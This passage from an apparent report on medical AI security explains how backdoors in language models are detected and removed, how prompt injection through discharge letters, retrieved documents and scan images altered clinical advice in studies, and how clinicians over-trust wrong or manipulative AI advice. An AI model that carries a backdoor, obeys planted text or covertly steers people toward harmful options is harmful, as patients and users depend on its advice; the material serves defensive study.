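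A knowledge graph can be used to catch a false statement about a drug, but this check will miss a true statement that is wrong for the patient. In the newborn's case, for example, the advice to offer reassurance left out a necessary drug but asserted no false relationship, so a check against the graph might not have flagged it.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who suspects a backdoor can try to work out the trigger from the model. For an image classifier with a few possible answers, the usual method is a search that resembles an evasion attack. The defender picks one answer, such as "no tumour", and looks for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier give that answer for nearly every image. The defender then repeats the search for the other answers. If one answer needs a far smaller pattern than the rest, that pattern may be a trigger.

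The method is much harder to apply to language. A defender can follow a gradient by changing pixels in small steps, but there are no intermediate steps between two words. Trying every combination is impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers, and testing a million a second would take about a billion years.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to shorten the search. They work at Microsoft, and their scanner exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger, and it has four steps:

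1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing words. The model often produces whole poisoning examples, trigger included.
2. It groups the resulting texts and extracts the fragments that keep recurring.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and gives it a score based on how the model reacts.
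4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three signs of a trigger, averaged over the questions. The first sign is in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. When a trigger is present, the tokens of the question draw little on it, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The second is a drop in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next word. A model that is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 words has an entropy of about 10 bits. If a trigger gives one of those words a probability of 99%, entropy falls to about 0.2 bits. The third sign is that the model's normal answer becomes unlikely.

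The scanner identified 36 of the 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor (87.8%) and raised no alarm on 13 clean models. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In the five misses, either the scanner had not isolated the trigger from the leaked text or the trigger had not ranked in the top ten. Thirteen clean models is a small sample, and a scanner with a true false alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no alarm on any of them.

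Decision support is more like the second experiment, in which the trigger made models write insecure code and the harmful output differed from one question to the next. The scanner found a working trigger in five of six models, though one of those five triggers did not resemble the real one. But to recognise the harm in the last step, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a program that finds security flaws in code. A hospital would need an equivalent test for bad medical advice and would have to guess what sort of bad advice to look for.

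Many backdoors respond to approximate triggers, which also helps the scanner. In one small model, a single token of the original trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger could set off harmful responses. But when Souly and colleagues tried similar-looking triggers on their models, the models mostly kept behaving normally. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger.

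Memorisation is no more dependable. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 samples from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one had anything to do with it. The samples were short and all used the same settings, so the experiment tested the scanner's premise but not the complete scanner. Still, it suggests that a backdoor tied to a subject leaks less than one tied to a fixed string. Qin, Hua and colleagues had similar trouble finding triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Even though they assumed that the defender already knew the harmful behaviour, their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but not in more realistic ones.

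### Inspecting weights and activations

A defender can also look for traces of a backdoor in a model's weights, without running the model. The defender collects clean and backdoored models of the same design, computes statistics on their weights, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Checking a model is then fast, but someone must first build the collection, and a hospital buying one unusual model has nothing to compare it with.

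The largest test of these methods was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020 and expanded in 2022 to cover more kinds of AI and the removal of backdoors. Research teams built detectors, and evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, conclude that weight analysis worked best on small models for which reference sets were available and much worse on large ones. Trigger reconstruction needed more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on larger models.

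Detectors also transferred poorly between fields. A method that worked on images often failed on language, and the teams had to do substantial work to adapt it. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Microsoft's results, published within weeks of that report, are a partial exception, but only for models of up to 14 billion parameters and mostly for fixed triggers.

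TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that a model develops without an attacker. A model that has seen cows only in fields may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that association like a planted backdoor. A positive scan may therefore mean that a model was badly trained rather than sabotaged. The defender still has to fix the weakness, but needs other evidence before accusing the supplier of sabotage.

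A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. It can learn to recognise when a backdoor is active. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests in which probes separated triggered cases from normal ones with an AUC above 0.99, though researchers had backdoored the models for the purpose. A probe can detect a backdoor only when an input activates it, so it is more useful for monitoring a system in use than for testing one before purchase.

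*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model that switches from English to French when its input contains a nine-token Latin phrase. Probes designed to identify the language still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, even though the model was about to write French. A defender who searched those layers for signs of French would have missed the backdoor and could have wrongly concluded that the model was safe.

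### Comparing a suspect model with another

Comparing two versions of a model avoids some of these problems, because the defender doesn't need to know what a backdoor looks like. A hospital that has both the original model and a supplier's modified version can look for differences that the supplier's stated changes don't explain. The simplest method is to give both versions the same inputs and compare their answers, but this reveals a backdoor only if one of the inputs happens to contain the trigger.

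Comparing models' internals can pick up weaker signals. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* compares the suspect model with a copy fine-tuned to match its activations, and looks for inputs on which the two still differ. This made the one relevant sample in 512 stand out, a signal too rare to find by reading samples at random.

A difference found by this method is not proof of an attack. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the largest outlier was a group of questions on topics politically sensitive in China. The researchers attributed this to deliberate censorship added during later training. The comparison had correctly detected hidden, topic-dependent behaviour, but whether that behaviour counts as a compromise depends on who put it there and whether the user was told.

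### Removing a backdoor

A defender who has found a backdoor can discard the model or try to repair it. Pruning is the most direct repair. The defender runs clean and triggered inputs through the model, finds the neurons that respond mainly to the trigger, and sets their output to zero. The defender then checks the model's accuracy on clean inputs and how often the attack still succeeds.

Pruning works well only if the backdoor has its own neurons. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters whose triggers switch the output language. The parts of the network that the triggers activated overlapped substantially with the parts that normally handle the new language, so removing them could damage the model's ordinary French or German. If a medical backdoor similarly used a model's knowledge of drugs, pruning it could make the model worse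 at prescribing.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) broke activations down into many separate features and found some that identified triggered text almost perfectly. Those features did not necessarily control what the model did next. Other features did, and removing them suppressed the triggered behaviour. A defender who removes only the features that best detect the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

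Further training on clean data is simpler because the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. But clean data contains no triggered inputs, so training on it doesn't directly correct the model's response to them. Souly and colleagues continued training models with the language-switching backdoor on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. Attack success fell slowly, and at different rates depending on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They had only three such cases and did not draw a general rule from them.

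Safety training has a worse record. *Sleeper Agents* tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but none of them removed its backdoors, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect. The likely danger is that the model learns to ignore the triggers testers tried but still responds to the real one. The poisoned medical models had no trigger, but TechSpot reports that instruction tuning and prompt changes also failed to undo the effect of the misinformation.

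Unlearning tries to erase a specific behaviour. If the defender has reconstructed the trigger, training can reverse the attacker's second goal:

minimise *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) − λ × *L*(*f*(*x* with *t*), *y\**)

The minus sign penalises the model for giving the attacker's answer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is too large, the penalty can outweigh the first term and ruin the model. Training the model on triggered inputs with correct answers is gentler. Both repairs depend on finding the right trigger, and a model may have more than one.

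*SCOUT* tested five defences on the therapy-diagnosis classifier. One of them, backdoor token unlearning (BTU), tries to erase what the model has learned about suspicious words. BTU reduced attack success from 100% to 73.19%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean inputs from 92.34% to 88.93%. SCOUT's own method performed best, leaving attack success at 44.18%, while the worst defence left it at 92.67%. Some of the defences filter the input instead of changing the model, so these figures compare ways of blocking attacks as well as ways of removing backdoors.

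Several newer methods try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations instead of its input and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a targeted version improved removal in the models tested. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a known backdoor and using the internal mechanisms it shares with the unknown one to remove the unknown one. However, Reese and colleagues describe complete removal without damage to normal performance as an unsolved problem. A repaired model may respond less often to a known trigger, but the defender can't be certain that no backdoor remains.

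### When a scan finds nothing

A negative scan is useful evidence that a model has no backdoor of a given kind if the scanner is good at finding that kind. Suppose that 1% of the models in a public repository have a backdoor, and that a scanner finds 87.8% of them with no false alarms, as Microsoft's did for backdoors that produce a fixed output. Among models that pass the scan, the share with a backdoor falls to about 0.12%, an eightfold reduction.

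If half of the backdoors are of a kind that the scanner cannot detect, about 0.56% of the models that pass still have a backdoor, so the scan cuts the initial 1% risk by less than half. An attacker who knows which scanner the repository uses will choose a backdoor that it misses, and a clean result then hardly lowers the probability that the model has one. The 1% is an assumption, since nobody has measured how common backdoors are in models that people actually use.

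Attackers can use triggers other than a fixed phrase. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* describes triggers based on writing style and sentence structure. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks that scatter several trigger words across the parts of a prompt and activate only when all of them are present. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that is activated by fine-tuning. A hospital could scan such a model, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on its own records, so a scan before fine-tuning doesn't replace one afterwards.

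Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also reports that the company has not tested the scanner on models that handle images as well as text, and recommends using it as one component among several. The scanner requires the model files, so a hospital that uses a proprietary model over the internet can't run it. The hospital has to ask the supplier what it scanned for and whether it scanned the version now in use.

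A poisoned medical model like those Alber and colleagues trained has no trigger, so it would pass even a perfect trigger scan. To detect the poisoning, a defender would have to check the model's answers on specific medical topics against a trusted source. A negative scan shows only that one method failed to find one kind of backdoor in one version of the model.

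## Prompt injection and planted evidence

A model with sound training data and no backdoor can still give advice the attacker chose if hostile text reaches it along with the question. In prompt injection, the attacker writes a few sentences in ordinary language and puts them where the system will read them. The attack doesn't require gradients, a training run or a copy of the model.

### Why a model can't separate instructions from data

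Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. When a hospital's records program searches for a patient by name, it can send the search command and the name to the database separately, so the database never runs a name as a command. A language model has no equivalent. The application joins its standing instructions, the clinician's question and the patient's record into a single sequence of tokens, and the model repeatedly estimates:

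P(next token | all tokens so far)

Any text to the right of the bar can influence the answer, whoever wrote it. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) write in *What the model knows but does not say* that language models operate directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. The models have the same weakness when the text is a court filing or a request for a bank transfer.

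Developers use special tokens to mark where the standing instructions end and the user's message begins, and they train the model to give the standing instructions priority. But the model learns this priority only from examples, and no separate program enforces it. It is also hard to specify which instructions the model should ignore. A model that ignored every instruction in a patient's record would resist injected commands but would be little use to a doctor. A discharge letter is full of instructions that a good summary has to include, such as to stop a blood thinner before surgery or repeat a scan in six months.

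### From a discharge letter to a changed prescription

Hauke and colleagues tried to make Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, recommend the blood pressure drug nifedipine by planting a passage in the middle of hospital discharge letters. The application put the whole letter in the prompt with a clinical question. The planted passage made the model much more likely to choose "nifedipine" at the point in its answer where it named a drug.

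None of the answers to clean letters recommended nifedipine. When the passage was disguised as the institution's own prescribing note, 35 of 50 answers recommended the drug. When the passage used control tokens, the special markers that structure a model's input, all 50 did.

The two versions also left different traces. In 30 of the 50 answers to letters with the prescribing note, the model cited the note as its reason, which would give a careful reader something to check. With the control tokens, no answer mentioned an instruction, and nifedipine appeared as one reasonable option among several drugs of its class. A hospital could strip control tokens from incoming letters, because no genuine letter needs them, but prescribing notes would be harder to remove because hospitals also write genuine ones.

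An injection can also make a system leave out information. In another test, Hauke and colleagues planted a style guide that called for a reassuring tone. In one case, the summary written without the injection named a kidney cancer, while the one written with it offered only general reassurance.

### Commands and persuasion

Some injected text instructs the model to do something, such as ignore a finding or prefer a drug. Other text supplies false evidence, such as a fake guideline, an invented expert opinion or a made-up test result, that leads the model to the attacker's conclusion. The note in the newborn's case was of the second kind, since it contained no instructions.

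A reader or a filter can often recognise a command planted in a patient record without knowing any medicine, because it addresses software instead of a colleague. Planted evidence is harder to recognise because it resembles the text around it. Records contain opinions from other doctors, extracts from guidelines and results from other hospitals, and some of these are wrong even when nobody has attacked the system. A reader has to know the guideline or the patient to recognise a false one. Training a model to obey only its standing instructions doesn't solve this problem, because its developers intend it to weigh the evidence in a record.

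Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, compared inserted commands with changes to clinical content. They gave 21 models 500 invented patient cases, each with an authentic guideline excerpt and an altered copy, and asked which to trust. The models chose the altered copy 40.6% of the time, while random guessing would have given 50%.

| Change to the guideline | Altered copy chosen |
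|---|---|
| Drug safety warning removed | 61.7% |
| Allergy information removed | 54.9% |
| Dose changed | 54.2% |
| Command inserted | 43.8% |
| Invented journal citation added | 39.3% |
| Marked as an archived version | 11.9% |

Models were good at noticing an old version label, which requires no medical knowledge, but did worse than chance when a safety warning was missing. The counts for the ten kinds of change add up to about 12,000, but the experiment had only 10,500 choices, so the smaller differences between their rates may not be reliable. The overall pattern is still a problem for defenders, because an attacker who deletes a warning adds no hostile text for a filter to find, and in 67.2% of the wrong choices the model described the two versions as equivalent.

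A false detail can mislead a model without any argument to support it. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 simulated cases and put one fabricated detail in each: a laboratory test, a physical or radiological sign, or a disease. The six models they tested repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. A prompt designed to reduce such errors lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, from 53% to 23%. Removing the randomness from the models' choice of words made no significant difference.

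These percentages measure how often a model accepts a false premise. An answer counted as a failure if it built on the invented detail, even if the recommended treatment would have been the same without that detail.

Eyal Klang, who worked on both of these studies, draws a broader conclusion in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement of a related study. He argues that a claim's wording affects these models more than its correctness, and that they can repeat a fabricated recommendation from a discharge note as if it were standard care.

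### The medical-advice study

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested three small commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one on every model three times with an injection and three times without, for a total of 216 six-turn dialogues. The attack altered the patient's message at the third turn, and it succeeded if the model made an unsafe recommendation at the fourth.

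Injections succeeded in 102 of 108 dialogues (94.4%). In the 108 dialogues without an injection, the models made four unsafe recommendations. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave the attacker's answer every time, and Claude did so in 30 of 36 dialogues. When the patient then asked about safety, the bad advice persisted to the sixth turn in 75 of the 108 attacked dialogues, but in only 14 of Claude's 36.

Five clinicians had sorted the scenarios by the harm that the advice could do.

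| Harm level | Examples of the advice | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Red ginseng for diabetes or high blood pressure | 27 of 27 |
| High | Red ginseng for rectal bleeding, or the opioid oxycodone for a cough | 33 of 36 |
| Extremely high | Thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy, or oxycodone for a tension headache | 42 of 45 |

Lee and colleagues' text reverses the last two counts. But their list contains four high-harm scenarios and five extremely high-harm ones, and they attacked each scenario nine times, which gives 36 and 45 attacks respectively.

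The similar success rates don't show that the models were insensitive to danger, because the researchers used a stronger attack for the most dangerous advice. For the moderate and high levels, they tailored a subtle suggestion to the patient's circumstances. For the extremely high level, where subtle suggestions often failed, they switched to invented meta-analyses and guidelines. Even so, Claude refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts.

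In October 2025, the team tried a refined attack on three flagship models, using only the thalidomide scenario and five runs per model. It succeeded in all five runs against both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five against Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In the one failed attack, the injected content appeared in the dialogue, but the model then corrected itself. Five runs show that the attack can work on a stronger model, but they are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. An attack that works 60% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of succeeding in all five runs.

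In the flagship test, Lee and colleagues simulated malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension, that added hidden text to the message before it was sent. As with altered scans, an attacker with that much control could often rewrite the answer instead. An attacker could also use a letter or a guideline, without needing access to the patient's browser, but Lee and colleagues didn't test either route.

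### Planted documents in retrieval

A retrieval system typically converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same for the question, and fetches the documents whose numbers are closest. An attacker has to get a document into the collection, word it so that it matches the questions of interest, and make it convincing enough to change the answer. The attack works only if all three steps succeed, so their probabilities multiply. For example, if a poisoned document already in the collection is retrieved for 10% of relevant questions and leads to severely harmful advice in 40% of those cases, it produces such advice for 4% of relevant questions.

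*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark, measures the last of these steps. Of its 9,697 items, 644 are direct attacks in the user's question, 582 are attacks through a retrieved document, and the rest are benign or borderline. In every retrieval attack, the poisoned document has already reached the model.

The researchers tested 13 open models, including several trained specifically for medicine, and had another language model grade the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. An attack counted as successful if the answer was graded 2 or above. They also reported the share of answers graded 3 or above, which they call the Clinical Harm Event Rate. The table shows results for five of the models with no added defence.

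| Model | Direct: attack success | Direct: severe harm | Retrieved: attack success | Retrieved: severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 64.1% |

Poisoned documents succeeded equally often against Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but severe harm was more than 20 times as common with Llama. A hospital that compared only attack success would have missed this difference. Under retrieval attacks, many of the grade 2 answers had framing, citation or formatting problems, while direct attacks more often produced a concrete decision about treatment, dose or urgency. Medical training did not in itself protect models. Of all 13 models, the medical model MMed-Llama-3-8B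 had the highest rate of severe harm from retrieved documents.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions when someone adds a defence, so a developer who looks only at attack success could reject a useful one. With a combined filter on questions and documents, MedGemma-27B's rate of severe harm under retrieval attacks fell from 26.6% to 9.4%, while attack success rose slightly, from 56.2% to 57.8%. The test had 64 cases, so severe harm fell by 11 cases and attack success rose by one.

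MPIB's absolute rates warrant more caution because the grading model returned an unreadable verdict on 27.2% of the attacked cases, and MPIB counted all of these as unsafe. This raises both measures equally, so it can't explain the gap between them for a given model, but it may account for part of Llama's 37.5%. The comparison between direct and retrieval attacks is also imperfect because MPIB built the direct attacks from medical exam questions and the retrieval attacks from questions about published research.

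The order in which documents reach the model can matter as much as their content. In the guideline experiment, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues found that models chose the altered copy about 63% of the time when it came first and about 18% when it came second. An attacker who gets a document to the top of the search results may therefore make the model more likely both to receive it and to choose it. The experiment used only two documents and no actual search, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a full retrieval system.

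### Instructions hidden in images

Models that interpret images can also read words in them, so an attacker can put a prompt injection in a scan. The attacker only has to add text and doesn't need the model's gradients, unlike in the evasion attacks on X-ray classifiers. The same text may work on models from several companies.

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tried to make four models overlook confirmed cancers in images from 18 patients. The images included CT and MRI scans, endoscopy images, tissue slides and photographs of skin. In 594 attacks, they placed an instruction in the written prompt, in the image itself or in the image shown just before it.

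| Model | Cancers missed without attack | Cancers missed with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Clusmann and colleagues subtracted the cancers each model missed without an attack before reporting attack success rates of 67% for GPT-4o and 51% for Reka Core. Without this subtraction, Reka Core would look more vulnerable than GPT-4o because it was worse at finding cancer to begin with. None of the four models was close to clinical quality, and they correctly named the pictured organ only 59% to 80% of the time.

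Tiny or low-contrast text, which people would struggle to see, impaired GPT-4o and Reka Core about as much as large, clear text. On Claude 3 Opus, lowering the contrast cut the share of missed cancers from 69% to 14%, perhaps because the model couldn't read the faint words. A model that reads faint text better might not be protected. Such text could enter a hospital's system because, as Clusmann and colleagues point out, hospitals routinely receive images from outside radiologists, sometimes on unprotected discs.

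Text in an image can mislead a model as well as give it instructions. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) added misleading text to surgical video and tested four models on 100 clips. When the text stayed on screen for the whole clip, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model, fell from 80% to 50%, and that of Qwen 2.5-VL fell from 70% to 16%. When the text appeared in only one frame, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy stayed above 70%.

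Zhang and colleagues also looked more closely at bleeding. On ten clips with no bleeding, a caption that falsely reported it reduced Qwen's accuracy from 70% to 3%. On ten clips with bleeding, a false report of no bleeding, designed to look like ordinary device information, reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 80% to 50%. The researchers then asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before answering. The false caption corrupted these intermediate answers as well. Asking a model to show its reasoning may therefore produce a consistent explanation of a wrong answer. o4-mini-high also did worse when it reasoned step by step than when it answered directly.

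### From simulated cases to working hospitals

The chance that an injection harms a patient is the product of four probabilities: that hostile text enters the hospital's data, that the system includes it in a prompt, that it changes the advice, and that somebody acts on the advice. The experiments above mostly measure the third. They show that many models, including large, small, general and medical ones, follow hostile text once they receive it. Attack success rates vary partly because the models differ and partly because the tests count different outcomes as success, from repeating a false detail to recommending thalidomide.

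The other probabilities depend on the hospital, and the studies don't establish how a particular hospital's filters, access controls and staff would affect the outcome. If, hypothetically, one record in 100,000 contained an injection that worked 94.4% of the time, random sampling would find about one manipulated answer per 106,000 records. A patient whom an attacker had singled out would face a higher risk.

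Simulated cases are also simpler than real ones. Most of the tests used a short case or a single image, but a hospital record can run to hundreds of pages, where an injected sentence may have less influence. There is little evidence on this, but Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote a short and a long version of each case with the same medical content, and found that the models were slightly more likely to accept the false detail in the short one. A hospital may also be using a newer or older model than the ones in these studies, and it could behave differently.

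Tests on a complete application come closer to real use. *Why Trust Your Agent?* describes attacks on a working program that writes medical reports, tested with five commercial models. Text planted in a retrieved record succeeded in 31% of trials, and text in a clinical free-text field in 42%. Both rates are well below 94.4%, but the attacks and the definition of success also differed.

A redesign that restricted what each part of the program could access reduced the rates to 10% and 25%. It stopped nearly all attacks that tried to extract data or misuse the program's tools, but 32 of the 35 attacks that still succeeded changed the reported Covid-19 diagnosis. The software can forbid the actions needed to extract a patient's file, but it can't forbid the model from writing a diagnosis, because the hospital uses the model for that purpose.

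## Whether human reviewers catch manipulated advice

If software can't block a manipulated diagnosis, the next safeguard is the clinician who reads it. The US exemption for some decision-support software assumes that professionals will notice a bad recommendation if they can review the basis for it.

To notice manipulated advice, a clinician needs unaltered evidence, time to consult it, enough expertise to recognise a mistake, and some sign that the answer needs a closer look. An attack can remove some of these. The note about the newborn corrupted the evidence, and the control tokens that promoted nifedipine left no sign in the answer. Even without an attack, a clinician who checks every answer against the full record saves little time by using the system.

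### Automation bias

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information, and traces the idea to aviation research. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained the bias by how people allocate their attention. On that account, experts can accept bad advice because they are busy, not only because they are careless.

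The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Five radiology societies discuss both in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. A study of reviewers needs to measure both mistakes.

Advice can also influence a decision without being adopted. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians often adapted the AI's recommendation instead of accepting or ignoring it. A doctor who rejects a dangerously high dose and prescribes half of it may still give the patient too much.

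### Experiments with wrong advice

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest experimental estimate comes from Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggested ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

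| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones rather than with unaided reading, so part of each gap may come from the help that right suggestions gave. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) measured unaided reading in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Their radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, first alone and then with sham AI results, 12 of which were wrong. When the AI result for a cancer was normal, the share of cancers the radiologists failed to follow up rose from 2.7% to 33.0%. When the result for a healthy X-ray was abnormal, unnecessary follow-up rose from 51.4% to 86.0%. The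 analysis covered only five radiologists, and the missed cancers came from four X-rays, so the exact sizes of these increases are uncertain.

Experience may protect readers more in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 23.3% of the time, down from 63.3%. The rate for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%, though each group gave only 30 ratings.

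Language models give fluent reasoning along with their answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The half offered unmodified recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while the half offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the loss there was about twice as large. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the average probably includes physicians who never saw the errors.

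Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how correct and incorrect AI advice affected the same physicians. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then could revise their answers after seeing the answer and sources given by CORA, a retrieval system. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of the 171 decisions (64.3%) where they had been wrong and CORA was right. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 decisions (64.6%) and gave it up in the other 17.

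Other studies report much lower rates, partly because they also count cases where the AI was right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 pathology assessments, an automation bias rate of about 7%, but the 560 include assessments where the advice was right and couldn't have caused this error. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists were misled into adopting a wrong prediction in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%), but the AI was wrong in just 120, so the rate per wrong prediction is about one in ten. The rate per wrong prediction is more useful for security, since an attacker decides which patients get wrong advice.

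*Doctors vs. Algorithms* gives some reason to doubt that doctors will notice an AI's mistake later, when the patient's response doesn't fit. In the experiment, physicians gave more doses of a drug to patients whom an AI had wrongly classed as highly sensitive to it, and then judged the drug more effective in those patients. Their opinion of the AI's reliability made no measurable difference.

### Experiments with manipulative AI

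The AI in these experiments gave wrong advice, some of it by design, but the advice wasn't worded to persuade. An attacker can choose which patient to target, plant evidence for the wrong answer and make the advice persuasive. Most studies of AI built to mislead have tested members of the public rather than clinicians.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral assistant, one with a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, or one with the same aim and a list of psychological tactics. Participants rated their options before and after the conversation. In dilemmas about emotions and relationships, they moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the hidden-aim assistant and 12.8% with the neutral one. In financial choices, the rates were 61.4% and 28.3% according to the results section,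 but 62.3% and 35.8% according to the abstract, a large gap either way. Adding the tactics made little difference. At least three-quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative assistant called it helpful.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from Google DeepMind, found a less consistent effect. The study had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. It gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations about public policy, investments or food supplements, and compared the model's effect on people with that of one-sided information cards. On policy, the model changed minds more often than the cards did. Explicitly telling it to manipulate raised the share of its replies containing tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not significantly change its effect on participants.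 On supplements, the model without that instruction was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Results also differed between countries, so neither study gives a rate that a hospital could apply to its own doctors.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied the effect of explanations alone. They showed 205 people exam questions with an AI's answer, which was usually wrong, and a persuasive explanation. When participants said they were judging by the explanation, their average trust was 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they said they were relying on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76, but they did this in only about a fifth of their responses to wrong answers. The study measured trust rather than decisions, and it used self-reports of what participants had relied on. Still, the results fit the idea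 that reviewers need knowledge from outside the system, because wrong answers can come with persuasive explanations too.

### False statements and missing findings

A false statement gives the reviewer something to check. For example, a doctor who reads in a summary that a patient is allergic to penicillin can ask the patient. But if the summary leaves out a real allergy, nothing in it prompts the doctor to ask, and the doctor will find the omission only by reading the original record or by asking about allergies anyway.

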